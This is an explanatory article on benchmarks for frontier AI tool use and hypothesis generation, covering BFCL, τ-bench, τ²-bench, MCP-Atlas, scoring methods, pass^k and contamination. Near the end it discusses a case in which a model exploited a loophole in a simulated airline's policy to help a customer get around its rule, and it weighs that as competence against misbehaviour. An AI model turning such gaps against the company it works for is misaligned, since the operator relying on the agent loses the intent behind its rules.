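# Tool use and scientific hypothesis generation as measured capabilities of frontier AI models

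## Tool calls, hypotheses and how a benchmark scores them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most are language models, which take in text, and often images, and produce text. Scientific research draws on two of their abilities. Tool use means operating outside programs such as search engines, databases, code interpreters and laboratory software. Hypothesis generation means proposing scientific claims worth testing. Researchers measure both with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method.

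It makes sense to consider measurements of tool use and hypothesis generation together, because proposing a hypothesis and testing it both require evidence. Before proposing one, a model needs the relevant papers and data, and it needs tools to reach anything recent or specialised. A model that proposes well but searches badly will offer ideas that researchers have recently refuted. A model can also do part of the testing, again only through tools, by running an analysis or a simulation or by sending instructions to laboratory equipment.

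The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, covers both abilities using evidence published before December 2025. Bengio and colleagues found that tool use was improving fast but was still unreliable. The best systems succeeded half the time on software tasks lasting just over two hours, and reached 80% only on tasks of about 25 minutes. A pop-up advertisement on a website could derail a whole task. They also wrote that leading systems help researchers generate hypotheses, yet they listed science problems that need novel insight among those most experts agree AI cannot solve. Both statements can be true if the systems mainly make suggestions that people then sort and check, as in the report's example of researchers who designed new proteins with AI under high-level human guidance and then validated them in a laboratory.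 Scores have risen since, and the two-hour figure is out of date.

### One tool call

A language model on its own can only produce text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the usual result, in which the model suggests a list of steps, the user carries them out one by one, and the model guesses at whatever it cannot see. The model's knowledge also stops at the date its training data ends. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and whose training data ended in September 2024.

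A tool call is a structured request by a model to run an outside function, whose result then comes back to the model. Take an invented case. A biologist wants to know whether heat raises the activity of a yeast gene, GENX, and has connected a model to a database of measurements. The application sends the model her question together with a description of the available tool: its name (`get_expression`), a sentence on what it does ("returns the change in a gene's activity relative to normal conditions"), and the arguments it accepts, namely a gene and one of the conditions heat, cold or salt. Instead of an answer, the model produces this request:

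```json
{"call_id": "c1",
 "name": "get_expression",
 "arguments": {"gene": "GENX", "condition": "heat"}}
```

The application's own code then queries the database and packs up the reply:

```json
{"call_id": "c1",
 "output": {"fold_change": 3.1, "replicates": 4}}
```

The application sends the question, the tool description, the request and the reply back to the model. The model can then answer that heat roughly triples the gene's activity, based on four repeats of the measurement. Or it can make another call, this time with "salt", to see whether any kind of stress has the same effect. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, describes the same sequence of request, call, execution, second request and response.

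The model writes a database request, and other software decides whether and how to run it. So a failed task can have several causes that a single score doesn't separate: the model picked the wrong tool, spelled the gene in a way the database rejects, misread 3.1 as a percentage, or answered from memory without calling anything (by default, OpenAI lets the model make zero, one or several calls). A request can also be well formed but useless to the biologist, as one for GENX under "cold" would be. Correct formatting is weak evidence of skill, because developers can turn on a "strict" setting that forces the arguments into the declared format.

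Tool descriptions also affect how hard a test is. OpenAI's guide suggests an "intern test" of whether a person could use the function correctly given only the text the model gets. It also advises developers, as a soft rule, to offer fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn. Every description takes up some of the limited text a model can take in at once. A model may therefore do worse on a test with hundreds of vaguely described tools than on one with five clearly described tools, even if the tasks are the same.

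### Agents, harnesses and MCP

Most research tasks need a chain of calls in which later ones depend on earlier results. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, argue that the field's central problem has moved accordingly, from getting one call right to coordinating many, and they write the process down formally. At step *t* the model has the task and the history of everything so far. It chooses one of two kinds of action: call a tool *d* with arguments *u*, or finish with an answer *y*. A call has two effects,

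(fₜ, sₜ₊₁) ← Exec(dₜ, uₜ; sₜ)

where *f* is the feedback that returns to the model and *s* is the state of the outside world. Looking up GENX leaves *s* as it was. Deleting a file or booking a flight changes it, and then every later step starts from the altered state, which is why early mistakes are so costly in long tasks. Xu and colleagues define the goal as the largest expected value of *R* − λ·Cost, where *R* rewards success on the task, Cost covers such things as fees, delay and number of calls, and λ sets how much the cost matters. A leaderboard that shows only the share of tasks solved has in effect set λ to zero.

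An agent is a model that repeatedly chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a plain chatbot answer as the limiting case of an agent, with one model call and no outside action.

The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, instructions and limits. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) also includes permission rules and the policies for retries, timeouts and stopping. Bengio and colleagues call much the same thing "scaffolding". *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) points out that in machine learning "harness" used to mean the test suite, and some authors still use it that way. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an "agent harness", which lets the model act, from an "evaluation harness", which hands out the tasks and collects the grades.

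An agent's benchmark score reflects both the model and the harness. If the harness retries every failed database query three times, a model that writes sloppy queries will score higher than it would in a harness without retries.

Without a standard way to connect harnesses to tools, someone would have to write a separate connection for each pairing of application and tool. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to avoid this. Under MCP, a program called a server offers tools. The application asks the server for each tool's name, description and expected arguments, then passes the model's calls to the server in a common format. The MCP specification separates errors in the structure of a request from errors in running the tool, such as a date in the wrong format. Applications should return the second kind to the model so that it can correct its arguments and retry. Tests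 built on MCP can therefore measure both a model's first attempts and its recovery from mistakes.

Announcing the protocol's July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main developer kits. The revision removed sessions, so each request now stands alone. If a server has to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, it can return an identifier that the model must repeat in every later call about the basket. The maintainers found that this works better than hidden session state, though it also gives the model one more thing to lose track of in a long task.

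### What counts as a hypothesis

A scientific hypothesis is a specific claim, not yet established, that an observation or experiment could refute. An example is "GENX helps yeast survive heat by stabilising the cell membrane". If a biologist deleted the gene and the heated cells survived just as well, that would be evidence against the claim. "GENX may play some role in stress" is barely a hypothesis, because hardly any result would count against it. The database's 3.1 is a measurement, which might prompt a hypothesis or help to test one.

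Tests of hypothesis generation often run together four things that can come apart: proposing the claim, judging its novelty, testing it, and being right.

Proposing a hypothesis means stating it precisely enough that someone could check it. Judging its novelty means finding out whether anyone has proposed it before, which is largely a search problem that a model without access to recent papers is badly placed to solve. Testing it means choosing an observation that would come out differently if the hypothesis were false, making that observation, and interpreting the result correctly. Whether a hypothesis about yeast is right depends on the yeast rather than the model, and establishing it may take years.

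A model can do well at one of these and badly at the rest. In a rediscovery test, the model must propose a finding that researchers have already made but that the testers keep from it, so a perfect answer is correct but not new. Experts who rate ideas from a written summary judge how promising each idea looks, and a promising idea can still be false. A model that is given both a dataset and a hypothesis to check against it has not proposed anything. Novelty alone has little value, since most claims that nobody has made are wrong or pointless. When a developer announces that a system "generates hypotheses", it is worth asking which of the four, if any, have been measured.

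The harness matters here as well. Bengio and colleagues observe that scientific results such as AI-designed proteins and newly found algorithms often come less from the raw power of the latest model than from how researchers built the whole system around it.

### Four ways of scoring

Testers can grade both the transcript of an attempt at a task, which is the full record of what the model wrote, which tools it called and what it received, and the outcome, which is the state of the world at the end. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Testers who read only the last message would wrongly mark that attempt as a success.

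**Exact match** compares the model's answer with a stored one. It is fast, costs little to run and gives the same result every time. It suits questions with a single short answer, such as a company's revenue in a given quarter, but it rejects correct answers written in another form. If the stored answer is "3.1-fold", for example, "a 210% increase" fails even though it means the same thing. Exact match also gives a lucky guess the same score as a correct answer reached through sound work.

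A **verifier** is a program that checks or scores an answer without human judgement, and it can accept answers that nobody wrote down in advance. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, gives an agent a reported bug in a popular Python project and then runs the project's tests. The solution passes only if the failing tests now succeed and none of the others break. A verifier checks only what its author thought to check, so it can reject good work or accept flawed work. In one task from Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line, the tests required a script to be in a particular place that the instructions did not specify, so a competent agent could fail. On a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, a test of customer service, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, and the grader recorded a failure. As an example of the opposite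 error, Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which an agent's code worked, but people still had to do a good deal of repair to its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

A **rubric** is a list of separate criteria for grading an answer. It allows partial credit, so it suits reports and research plans. A grader might check whether the answer names the relevant earlier finding, whether it proposes a control experiment, and whether the sources support its claims. Vague criteria produce inconsistent grades. Hypotheses are also hard to grade this way because the rubric's author has to foresee what a good answer contains, so an excellent idea that nobody foresaw may score poorly.

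A **human or model judge** reads the answer and gives a verdict, or picks the better of two. Testers check the other methods against human experts' verdicts, but experts are slow and expensive, and they disagree about open-ended work. A language model can grade thousands of answers, but its grades vary between runs and testers have to calibrate them against human ones. A good judge of either kind can notice that a hypothesis is vague, contradicts itself or conflicts with known results, but cannot tell from the text whether it is true.

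In practice, rubrics and judges are used together, since a judge has to apply the rubric's criteria. Whatever the scoring method, a model's output varies between runs, so testers repeat each task and report figures such as pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the probability that all of them do.

Exact match cannot score the claim about GENX and the cell membrane until somebody knows the answer. A verifier works only for proposals a computer can run, such as an algorithm claimed to sort faster, and this claim is about living yeast. Rubrics and judges can score how well the idea is framed, but evidence for it has to come from an experiment. This is largely why automated scores for hypotheses are easiest to interpret in algorithm design and hardest in biology.

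### Contamination and saturation

Contamination is a model's exposure to test questions or answers, in training or during the test. It raises the score without a matching gain in ability, and outsiders can rarely rule it out because, according to Bengio and colleagues, most developers do not track or disclose it. Contamination invalidates a rediscovery test, since a model that saw the finding in training can recall it. Testers can guard against this by using findings published after the model's training data ended, but if the model can browse the web, a search for background evidence may turn up the paper that reported the finding. To measure tool use and hypothesis generation together, testers therefore have to give the model enough access to do research while keeping the answer out of reach.

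A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates models. This can happen quickly. Anthropic notes that language models went from 40% to over 80% on SWE-bench Verified in one year. The practical maximum may be below 100% because some tasks are faulty. If a frontier model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, Anthropic's engineers consider the task more likely to be broken than hard. A saturated benchmark also doesn't mean that models can do the underlying job, because test results tend to overstate how useful a system is in practice, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Developers still run tests that a model has mastered, since a sudden drop from near 100% is a good sign that an update has broken something.

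## Tests of single tool calls and of conversations with a customer

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), from the University of California, Berkeley, began by testing whether a model turns one request into the right call, which is the smallest thing a tool-use benchmark can measure. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) write in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that no standard test existed before because it is hard to decide when a call is valid and hard to collect a wide range of real functions. They gathered functions from experts and users and devised a way to judge a call by its structure, without running it.

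### How BFCL checks a call

Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a port of one part of the leaderboard to another testing framework, includes a typical item. A user describes a game in which a die lands on six 60% of the time, and asks for the odds of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model also receives the description of a function that calculates such probabilities from a whole number of trials `n`, a whole number of successes `k` and a decimal probability `p`. The accepted call is:

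```
calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)
```

A model that copied the percentage as the user wrote it would fail:

```
calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=60)
```

The function is right and so are two of the three arguments, but there is no partial credit.

BFCL catches the error in two ways. One is to parse the call into an abstract syntax tree, which represents the parts of a piece of code without its spacing and punctuation. The scorer then compares the function's name, its parameters and their types and values with the accepted ones. This allows more variation than comparing text. For example, a model can give the arguments in a different order and still pass, according to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026). Types must match, though, so `"0.6"` fails where a number is required, because the quotation marks make it text. According to *Reasoning through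 Exploration* (2025), lists must also be in the accepted order, and where a request needs several calls, one wrong call fails the whole set.

The other way is to run the call and check the result. The die question is scored this way. The accepted call returns about 0.0013, whereas putting 60 into the same formula gives an enormous negative number. Running the call can also allow correct answers in an unexpected form. Asking for exactly 15 rolls that are not sixes (`n=20, k=15, p=0.4`) gives the same probability, so a check of the result could accept it where a comparison of arguments would not. But someone has to build a working version of every function, while parsing needs only the descriptions and the accepted answers.

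*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) describes the basic groups of questions. "Simple" questions offer one function and need one call. "Multiple" questions offer several functions, of which one is right. "Parallel" questions need several calls, and "parallel-multiple" questions need several calls chosen from several functions. No call in these groups depends on the output of another. A biologist's question about GENX under heat and salt would fit the parallel group, but a task that requires looking up the gene's database identifier and using it in a second query would fit none. High scores on these groups are therefore weak evidence that a model can do research, where most calls depend on earlier ones.

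BFCL also contains requests that no available function can serve, where the right response is to call nothing. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that called a function named `lawsuit_search` when asked about traffic laws in Texas. The model made an unnecessary call on 17 of 240 such items, typically when the function's name or parameters overlapped with the request. A model that never called anything would get full marks here, so this score is informative only alongside the scores for making calls.

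### What later versions added

Experts wrote the questions in the first version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), and the second version added questions from users. According to the Gorilla project's software page, version 3 added conversations of several turns and tasks of several steps, and version 4 added tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to format. Patil and colleagues found that the best models did very well on single-turn calls but still had trouble with memory, decisions that depend on changing circumstances, and long tasks.

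In the multi-turn tests, the functions act on a simulated environment. A tester can run each call and inspect the state of the environment at the end of the turn, so a model gets credit for recovering from a mistake. *Switchcraft* (2026), which describes a program that sends each tool-calling request to the cheapest model likely to get it right, ran eight models on these tests. Depending on the model, 12% to 45% of correct turns included a failed call that the model had recovered from. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 77.3%. That score comes from the researchers' own run, not an official leaderboard, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models.

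On *Switchcraft*'s larger mix of tool-calling benchmarks, GPT-5.4 got 74.6% of calls right and the cheaper GPT-5.3-chat got 75.6%. *Switchcraft* attributes this to GPT-5.4's verbose reasoning, which occasionally corrupted the format of its calls. In a later comparison of two GPT-6 models, the cheaper Luna scored about two points higher than Sol. Differences this small probably reflect how the models format calls more than how well they understand them.

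All eight models failed the same requests, which made up about 14% of that mix. Some of these requests may be hard, but by Anthropic's rule of thumb, a task that every attempt fails is more likely to be broken. *Switchcraft* also found that BFCL's checker was significantly biased on every other benchmark tested, so BFCL-style scores on new questions need checking by hand. Nearly all of the benchmarks predate GPT-5.4's training cutoff, so contamination is possible.

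### A customer, a policy and a database

In BFCL's single-turn questions, the user states everything at the start. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), developed at the company Sierra, the agent has to draw information out of a person and obey a company's rules while it works. The benchmark has two settings, a shop and an airline. The shop has 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks. The airline has 500 customers, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 50 tasks, and its rules are more complicated, with baggage allowances that vary by membership tier and cabin.

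Each task involves two language models. One is the agent under test, which can see the policy and call the tools. The other plays the customer, following a hidden instruction, and sees only the agent's messages. In one shop task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants the one that saves more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. She is also described in the instruction as "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

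A competent agent might identify Mei from her name and postcode, open the order and look up cheaper beds and chairs. The policy lets a customer return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so the agent has to explain that she must choose between a return and an exchange. It works out how much each would save, tells her, waits for her confirmation and then calls the tool that records the return. Some tools only read the database, while others, like this one, change it.

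When the conversation ends, a program computes the reward:

*r* = *r*(action) × *r*(output)

Each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 only if the final database is identical to the one the task's author prepared, with the water bottle marked for return, the refund going to the right card and nothing else changed. The second is 1 only if the agent's messages contain the required information, here the strings "54.04" and "41.64". The order of the conversation and the number of look-ups don't affect the score.

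This works only if each task has exactly one correct final database. To find ambiguous instructions, Yao and colleagues ran every shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined the tasks with little or no success. Even so, four of the 40 GPT-4o failures they read came from typos or ambiguities in the instructions. They acknowledge that the rule can also be too lenient. An agent that returns the bottle without waiting for Mei's confirmation breaks the policy but still passes. And when the agent should refuse a request, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that does nothing satisfies the database check.

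Another test removed the policy from the agents' instructions to see whether they were using it. GPT-4o's score in the shop fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, since the shop's rules are close to common sense, but its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's airline score fell by barely a point, which suggests that it had hardly been using the rules. The airline score is therefore much better evidence that a model can follow unfamiliar rules.

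### When the customer has tools too

Customers who call technical support have to take some steps themselves, such as restarting the phone or turning off airplane mode. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecoms setting in which the simulated customer has 30 tools for reading and changing a mock phone. The agent controls only the company's side and has to talk the customer through the rest.

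They also replaced handwritten tasks in this setting with generated ones. Each basic fault has functions that create it (turn on airplane mode), fix it (turn it off) and check the result (is the phone connected?). A program combines these faults into larger problems and confirms that the complete fix works and that no partial fix does. This produced 2,285 tasks, of which they chose 114. Success depends on the final checks, so there is no need to match a whole database.

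The test was much harder when the agent had to work through another person. GPT-4.1 solved 74% of shop tasks and 56% of airline tasks but only 34% of telecoms tasks. When the agent had all the tools and there was no customer, success rose by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini, another OpenAI model. With the customer present, both models solved almost no problems that needed more than seven actions.

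The simulated customer also makes mistakes. Human annotators found errors in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of shop conversations and 16% of telecoms conversations. Most were harmless, but errors made the task impossible in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of shop conversations and 6% of telecoms conversations. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in telecoms to the phone, because a customer who has to read a status bar has fewer chances to make things up.

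A later release of τ²-bench, used in *MAD-OPD* (2026), has more than 75 fixes to its 165 airline and shop tasks. *MAD-OPD* also used Claude Opus 4.6 as the simulated customer, whereas Barres and colleagues had used GPT-4.1. Both the release and the simulated customer can change a score, so a τ²-bench result needs to be reported with both. It is also unclear whether any model makes a realistic customer. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) put human users into 165 τ-bench tasks, with the same agent and scoring, to measure how differently they behave from simulated ones.

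### One success in k attempts, or k successes

A company that handles a million requests cares whether its agent gets the same request right every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k (all *k* attempts succeed) to go with the older pass@k (at least one does).

Suppose a tester runs a task *n* times and *c* of the runs succeed. Now imagine drawing *k* of the recorded runs at random, where *k* is no larger than *n*. There are C(*n*,*k*) possible draws, C(*n*,*k*) being the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Of these draws, C(*c*,*k*) contain nothing but successes, so for this task

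pass^k = C(*c*,*k*) / C(*n*,*k*)

In the same way, C(*n*−*c*,*k*) draws contain nothing but failures, and every other draw contains at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n*−*c*,*k*) / C(*n*,*k*)

The tester averages pass^*k* and pass@*k* over all tasks. At *k* = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. If a model succeeds in six of eight runs of a task, 15 of the 70 possible draws of four runs contain only successes, so pass^4 is 21%. pass@4 is 100%, because every draw of four includes at least one success.

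Raising the observed success rate to the power *k* is simpler, and here gives 0.75⁴, or 32%. That estimate is too high on average, because a lucky set of runs raises it by more than an unlucky set lowers it. The counting formula is unbiased because every draw is a fair sample of *k* independent runs.

If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, and its attempts are independent, the probability that all eight attempts at a task succeed (pass^8) is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The probability that at least one succeeds is above 99.99%. An agent that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 90%. A company would find this second agent far easier to work with than one that fails unpredictably, since it could send the requests the agent never solves to a person.

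GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 tests, solved 61.2% of shop tasks on average, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. Its pass^8 would have been about 2% if every task had been equally hard, and 61% if it had always solved some tasks and never solved the rest. So it solved some tasks dependably, but many others only on some attempts. Of the 36 failures that were the agent's fault, 55% involved a wrong argument or wrong information, 25% a wrong decision under the policy, and 19% a request that it only partly completed.

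The right measure depends on whether failed attempts can be discarded without harm. A chemist who can cheaply test eight proposed molecules may need only one good candidate, so pass@8 is the relevant figure if the tests can identify that candidate. When an agent changes records, a failed attempt may do damage that a later success doesn't undo, so pass^k is closer to what users experience.

pass^k also magnifies faults in the test. If an error by the simulated customer ruins 13% of airline conversations, and these errors fall evenly across tasks, then a perfect agent would succeed in all of four attempts on only about 57% of tasks.

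### The leaked examples and the loophole

Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) ran τ-bench's airline tasks on models from different developers. One of its harnesses showed the model worked examples before each task. *TAU-bench Airline* records that HAL removed all of this harness's results on 8 December 2025 because the file of examples contained tasks from the test itself. Since the harness supplied these tasks during the test, the leak could occur even if the models had not seen them in training, and examining the models alone would not have revealed it.

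The best remaining score is 56%, shared by o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while GPT-5, a later model, scored 48%. Each result comes from a single run over 50 tasks, which gives a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the gap is too small to rank these models. A single run is also not enough to calculate pass^k for any *k* above 1. HAL has stopped adding models while its team works on measuring the reliability of agents. None of the listed models is newer than August 2025, so the board does not show how current models perform.

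Scoring errors are harder to spot than a leak. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed the complete records of 496 attempts at tasks from BFCL version 4, τ²-bench's shop and two benchmarks built on MCP, one of them MCP-Atlas. They disagreed with the official verdict on 92 attempts (18.5%). Some attempts were marked as failures even though the agent did what the user wanted, for instance because the stored answer was wrong or the scorer required one particular sequence of steps. Others passed with the work incomplete. The 18.5% figure pools four quite different benchmarks, and the paper also promotes a rival benchmark, so the figure is better read as a general warning than used to correct any one score.

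Wrong verdicts may affect some models more than others, which could distort rankings. In τ²-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline policy that helped the customer, but the benchmark counted this as a failure. A stronger model is more likely to find a solution that the task's author missed, and so more likely to lose marks for it. pass^k makes this worse, because a model that finds the loophole every time scores zero on that task at every *k*.

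Such a loophole could arise if an airline forbade changes to its cheapest tickets but let any passenger pay to upgrade. An agent could upgrade the ticket, which makes it changeable, and then change the flight, obeying the written policy at each step. Finding this combination takes reading the rules carefully and some planning, which is much of what the benchmark is supposed to measure. By that standard the model was competent, and the fault lies in the test's scoring, which rests on the assumption that the policy allows only one outcome.

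It could be called a failure because the agent works for the airline. A written policy is an imperfect record of what a company wants, and a company that bars changes to cheap tickets may well not want its agent to show customers how to get around the rule. A sensible human employee who noticed the gap might ask a supervisor first, and τ-bench's agents have a tool for transferring a case to a person. An employer would also have reason to worry about where else an agent would apply the same skill.

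Both views can be right, because one concerns the model's ability and the other its behavior. The recorded failure mismeasures the model's ability to reason about rules and use tools. Whether the model behaved as it should have depends on what the airline intended, and nobody has decided that for a simulated company. The benchmark's maintainers could settle it by closing the loophole in the policy or by accepting both final databases. Vaghasiya and colleagues propose a more general remedy: recording separately whether the agent used its tools correctly, whether it completed the task and whether the outcome passes verification. Separate records would at least distinguish an unforeseen solution from a failed booking.

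## Tests of finding and combining unfamiliar tools

The customer-service agents in τ-bench work with a small set of tools chosen for the job. A researcher's agent may have dozens of tools from different providers, most of them irrelevant to the question, and has to work out which ones can provide the evidence. Several benchmarks test this by connecting agents to real MCP servers. The one with the most tasks, *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), has 1,000 tasks and 36 servers offering 220 tools. Most of the servers are for general uses such as web search, maps, databases and running code. A few are closer to research. Thirty tasks need PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, and 51 need a register of clinical trials.

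### A request that names no tool

Each MCP-Atlas task is a single message in everyday language that doesn't name any server, tool or parameter. The agent sees 15.2 tools on average and needs 4.1 of them. The rest are distractors that the task's writer chose because they look plausible. Almost all tasks (98.6%) need tools from at least two servers, and in most of them later calls depend on the results of earlier ones. Experts took 4.6 hours on average to write and check a task.

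In one task, a user who is studying advertising asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman, and for the date and locality of "our campaign with the biggest engagement rate" among those started between 2015 and 2023. The agent has 12 tools and needs three: one that searches an archive of scientific papers, one that searches Notion (an online workspace for notes and databases), and one that queries a Notion database. The nine distractors include three other Notion functions, tools for searching Slack messages, and a tool that reads a store of remembered facts. The only clue to where the campaign data are stored is the user's mention of "our own online database".

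Scale AI, the company that runs the benchmark, published two models' answers. GLM 4.5 found the paper but then looked for the campaigns in the store of remembered facts, which held records about a construction company, and reported that it could find no campaign data. GPT-5 queried the right database and found that three campaigns tied for the highest engagement rate, at 15%. It reported the earliest and listed the other two in a note.

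### Scoring an answer claim by claim

Each task's correct answer is split into separate factual claims, 4.7 on average. The advertising task has five: the paper's title, its abstract, the three-way tie, the three start dates and the three localities. A model judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, compares the agent's final answer with one claim at a time and gives 1 if the answer fully covers the claim, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The answer's coverage is the average of these scores, and the answer passes if that average is at least 0.75.

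Suppose an agent gets the title, the abstract and the tie right, gives only two of the three dates and leaves out the localities. Its coverage is

(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 5 = 0.70

and it fails. GLM 4.5 scored 0.40, for the title and the abstract. An agent that gave all three dates but no localities would score 0.80 and pass, even though the user had asked for the locality. So a pass doesn't guarantee a complete answer, and the choice of threshold matters a good deal. With a threshold of 0.90 instead of 0.75, GPT-5.5's pass rate falls from 75.3% to 56.4%.

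The score doesn't depend on which tool calls the agent uses to reach its answer. The authors recorded a correct sequence of calls for each task, but they used it only to check that the task was solvable and to diagnose failures. The drawback is that the judge isn't shown any tool calls, so a correct guess counts as much as a fact the agent looked up. An invented detail lowers the score only if it conflicts with one of the claims.

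### Progress and re-scoring

Bandi and colleagues tested 20 models, using the servers as they stood in May 2026. Meta's Muse Spark passed the most tasks, 82.2%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 79.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 78.2%. Eight models scored between 67.6% and 76.8%, and the other nine scored lower, with Claude Haiku 4.5 last at 40.2%. The best open model, GLM-5.1, scored 75.6%, about the same as GPT-5.5.

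Gaps of a few points near the top mean little, because the 95% confidence intervals for the top three models overlap and the choice of judge moves each model's score by 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points. Opus 4.7 ranked second with Gemini as the judge, third with GPT-5.4 and fifth with Claude Opus 4.6, so the Claude judge showed no sign of favoring the newer Claude model.

Bandi and colleagues released a random half of the tasks and kept the other half private to check for contamination. Nineteen of the 20 models did better on the public half, by an average of 8.4 points for OpenAI's models and 3.8 for the open models. Slightly easier public tasks could explain the higher scores, but they don't obviously explain why the gap was larger for OpenAI's models. Because Bandi and colleagues compared few models from each developer, they treat the pattern as a reason to investigate and not as evidence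 of contamination.

Scores from before and after April 2026 are not comparable. That month, Scale AI switched to a stronger judge, let agents retry after temporary tool errors, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 tool calls. The turn limit had penalized models that make one call per turn, because other models could make several. Scale AI then re-scored the models already on its leaderboard.

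Claude Opus 4.5 led Scale AI's earlier leaderboard with 62.3%. Under the new rules it scores 69.8%, in the middle group. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 43.8% to 59.5% and Gemini 3 Pro from 54.1% to 70.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had been eight points behind Opus 4.5 and is now about level with it. Muse Spark's 82.2% is 12.4 points above Opus 4.5's new score. It is about 20 points above the old score, but 7.5 of those points come from the re-scoring.

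Scale AI has since added newer models, which it ran itself under the new rules. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 88.1%, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 scored 85.8%, each plus or minus about two points. The benchmark is nearing saturation, at least at the 0.75 threshold. The highest achievable score is probably below 100%, because some claims can be recovered only from an ambiguous reading of the request, as Bandi and colleagues acknowledge. A stricter threshold would separate the leading models for longer. At 0.90, the original Muse Spark passed 71.2% of tasks and Opus 4.7 passed 63.2%, a gap of eight points, compared with three at the usual threshold.

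### Where failed attempts go wrong

A language model picked the main cause of each of about 6,900 failures from 11 options, after reading the record of the attempt, the missed claims and the correct sequence of calls. Bandi and colleagues group four of these causes as tool-call failures (36.7% of all failures) and the other seven as cognitive failures (63.3%).

| Main cause | What the agent did | Share of failures |
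|---|---|---|
| **Tool-call failures** | | **36.7%** |
| No tool use | Answered from memory | 10.5% |
| Poor error recovery | Repeated a failing call or gave up | 10.3% |
| Wrong tool | Chose a tool that could not answer the question | 9.0% |
| Malformed call | Gave the right tool the wrong arguments | 6.9% |
| **Cognitive failures** | | **63.3%** |
| Early termination | Stopped with part of the task undone | 18.7% |
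| Task misunderstanding | Answered a different question | 15.1% |
| Faulty synthesis | Combined correct results wrongly | 12.0% |
| Misread result | Took the wrong row or field from a result | 7.6% |
| Invented fact | Stated something that no tool had returned | 4.1% |
| Logical error | Reasoned wrongly from correct data | 4.1% |
| Broken constraint | Ignored a condition in the request | 1.7% |

The labels depend on a model's judgment, and the line between the two groups is debatable. A model that answers from memory may be able to call a tool but choose not to, and picking the wrong tool is also a choice. Counting both as cognitive failures would leave only 17.2% of failures in the tool-call group. Under either grouping, most failures on this test have little to do with the skill that BFCL's single-turn questions measure.

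OpenAI's o3 Pro is the most extreme case. It is a strong reasoning model on mathematics and coding tests, but it passed only 44.5% of tasks. In 40.1% of its failures, or more than a fifth of all tasks, it made no tool call. Reasoning can't replace a tool call in tasks like the advertising one, because a model can't work out the contents of a private database by reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 also made no call in about a quarter of their failures. Bandi and colleagues ran o3 Pro and Haiku 4.5 at their default reasoning settings and most of the leading models at high or maximum effort, so the two models' low scores may partly reflect the settings.

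Among stronger models, a smaller share of failures comes from stopping early and a larger share from combining results wrongly. Early stopping fell from 36.3% of failures in Claude Opus 4.6 to 3.8% in Opus 4.7, while errors in combining results rose from 8.7% to 25.0%. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, early stopping fell from 41.4% to 3.6% and errors in combining results rose from 11.2% to 19.8%.

As a share of all tasks, early stopping fell from about 8% for Opus 4.6 to 1% for Opus 4.7, while faulty synthesis rose from 2% to 5%. Faulty synthesis therefore makes up a larger share of failures only partly because other failures became rarer. Each failure is assigned one main cause, and an agent that stops halfway never gets to the step of combining its evidence. Opus 4.7 gets further into the task and then makes mistakes that Opus 4.6 often stopped too early to make. This may be why the pass rate rose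 by only 2.3 points even though early stopping nearly disappeared.

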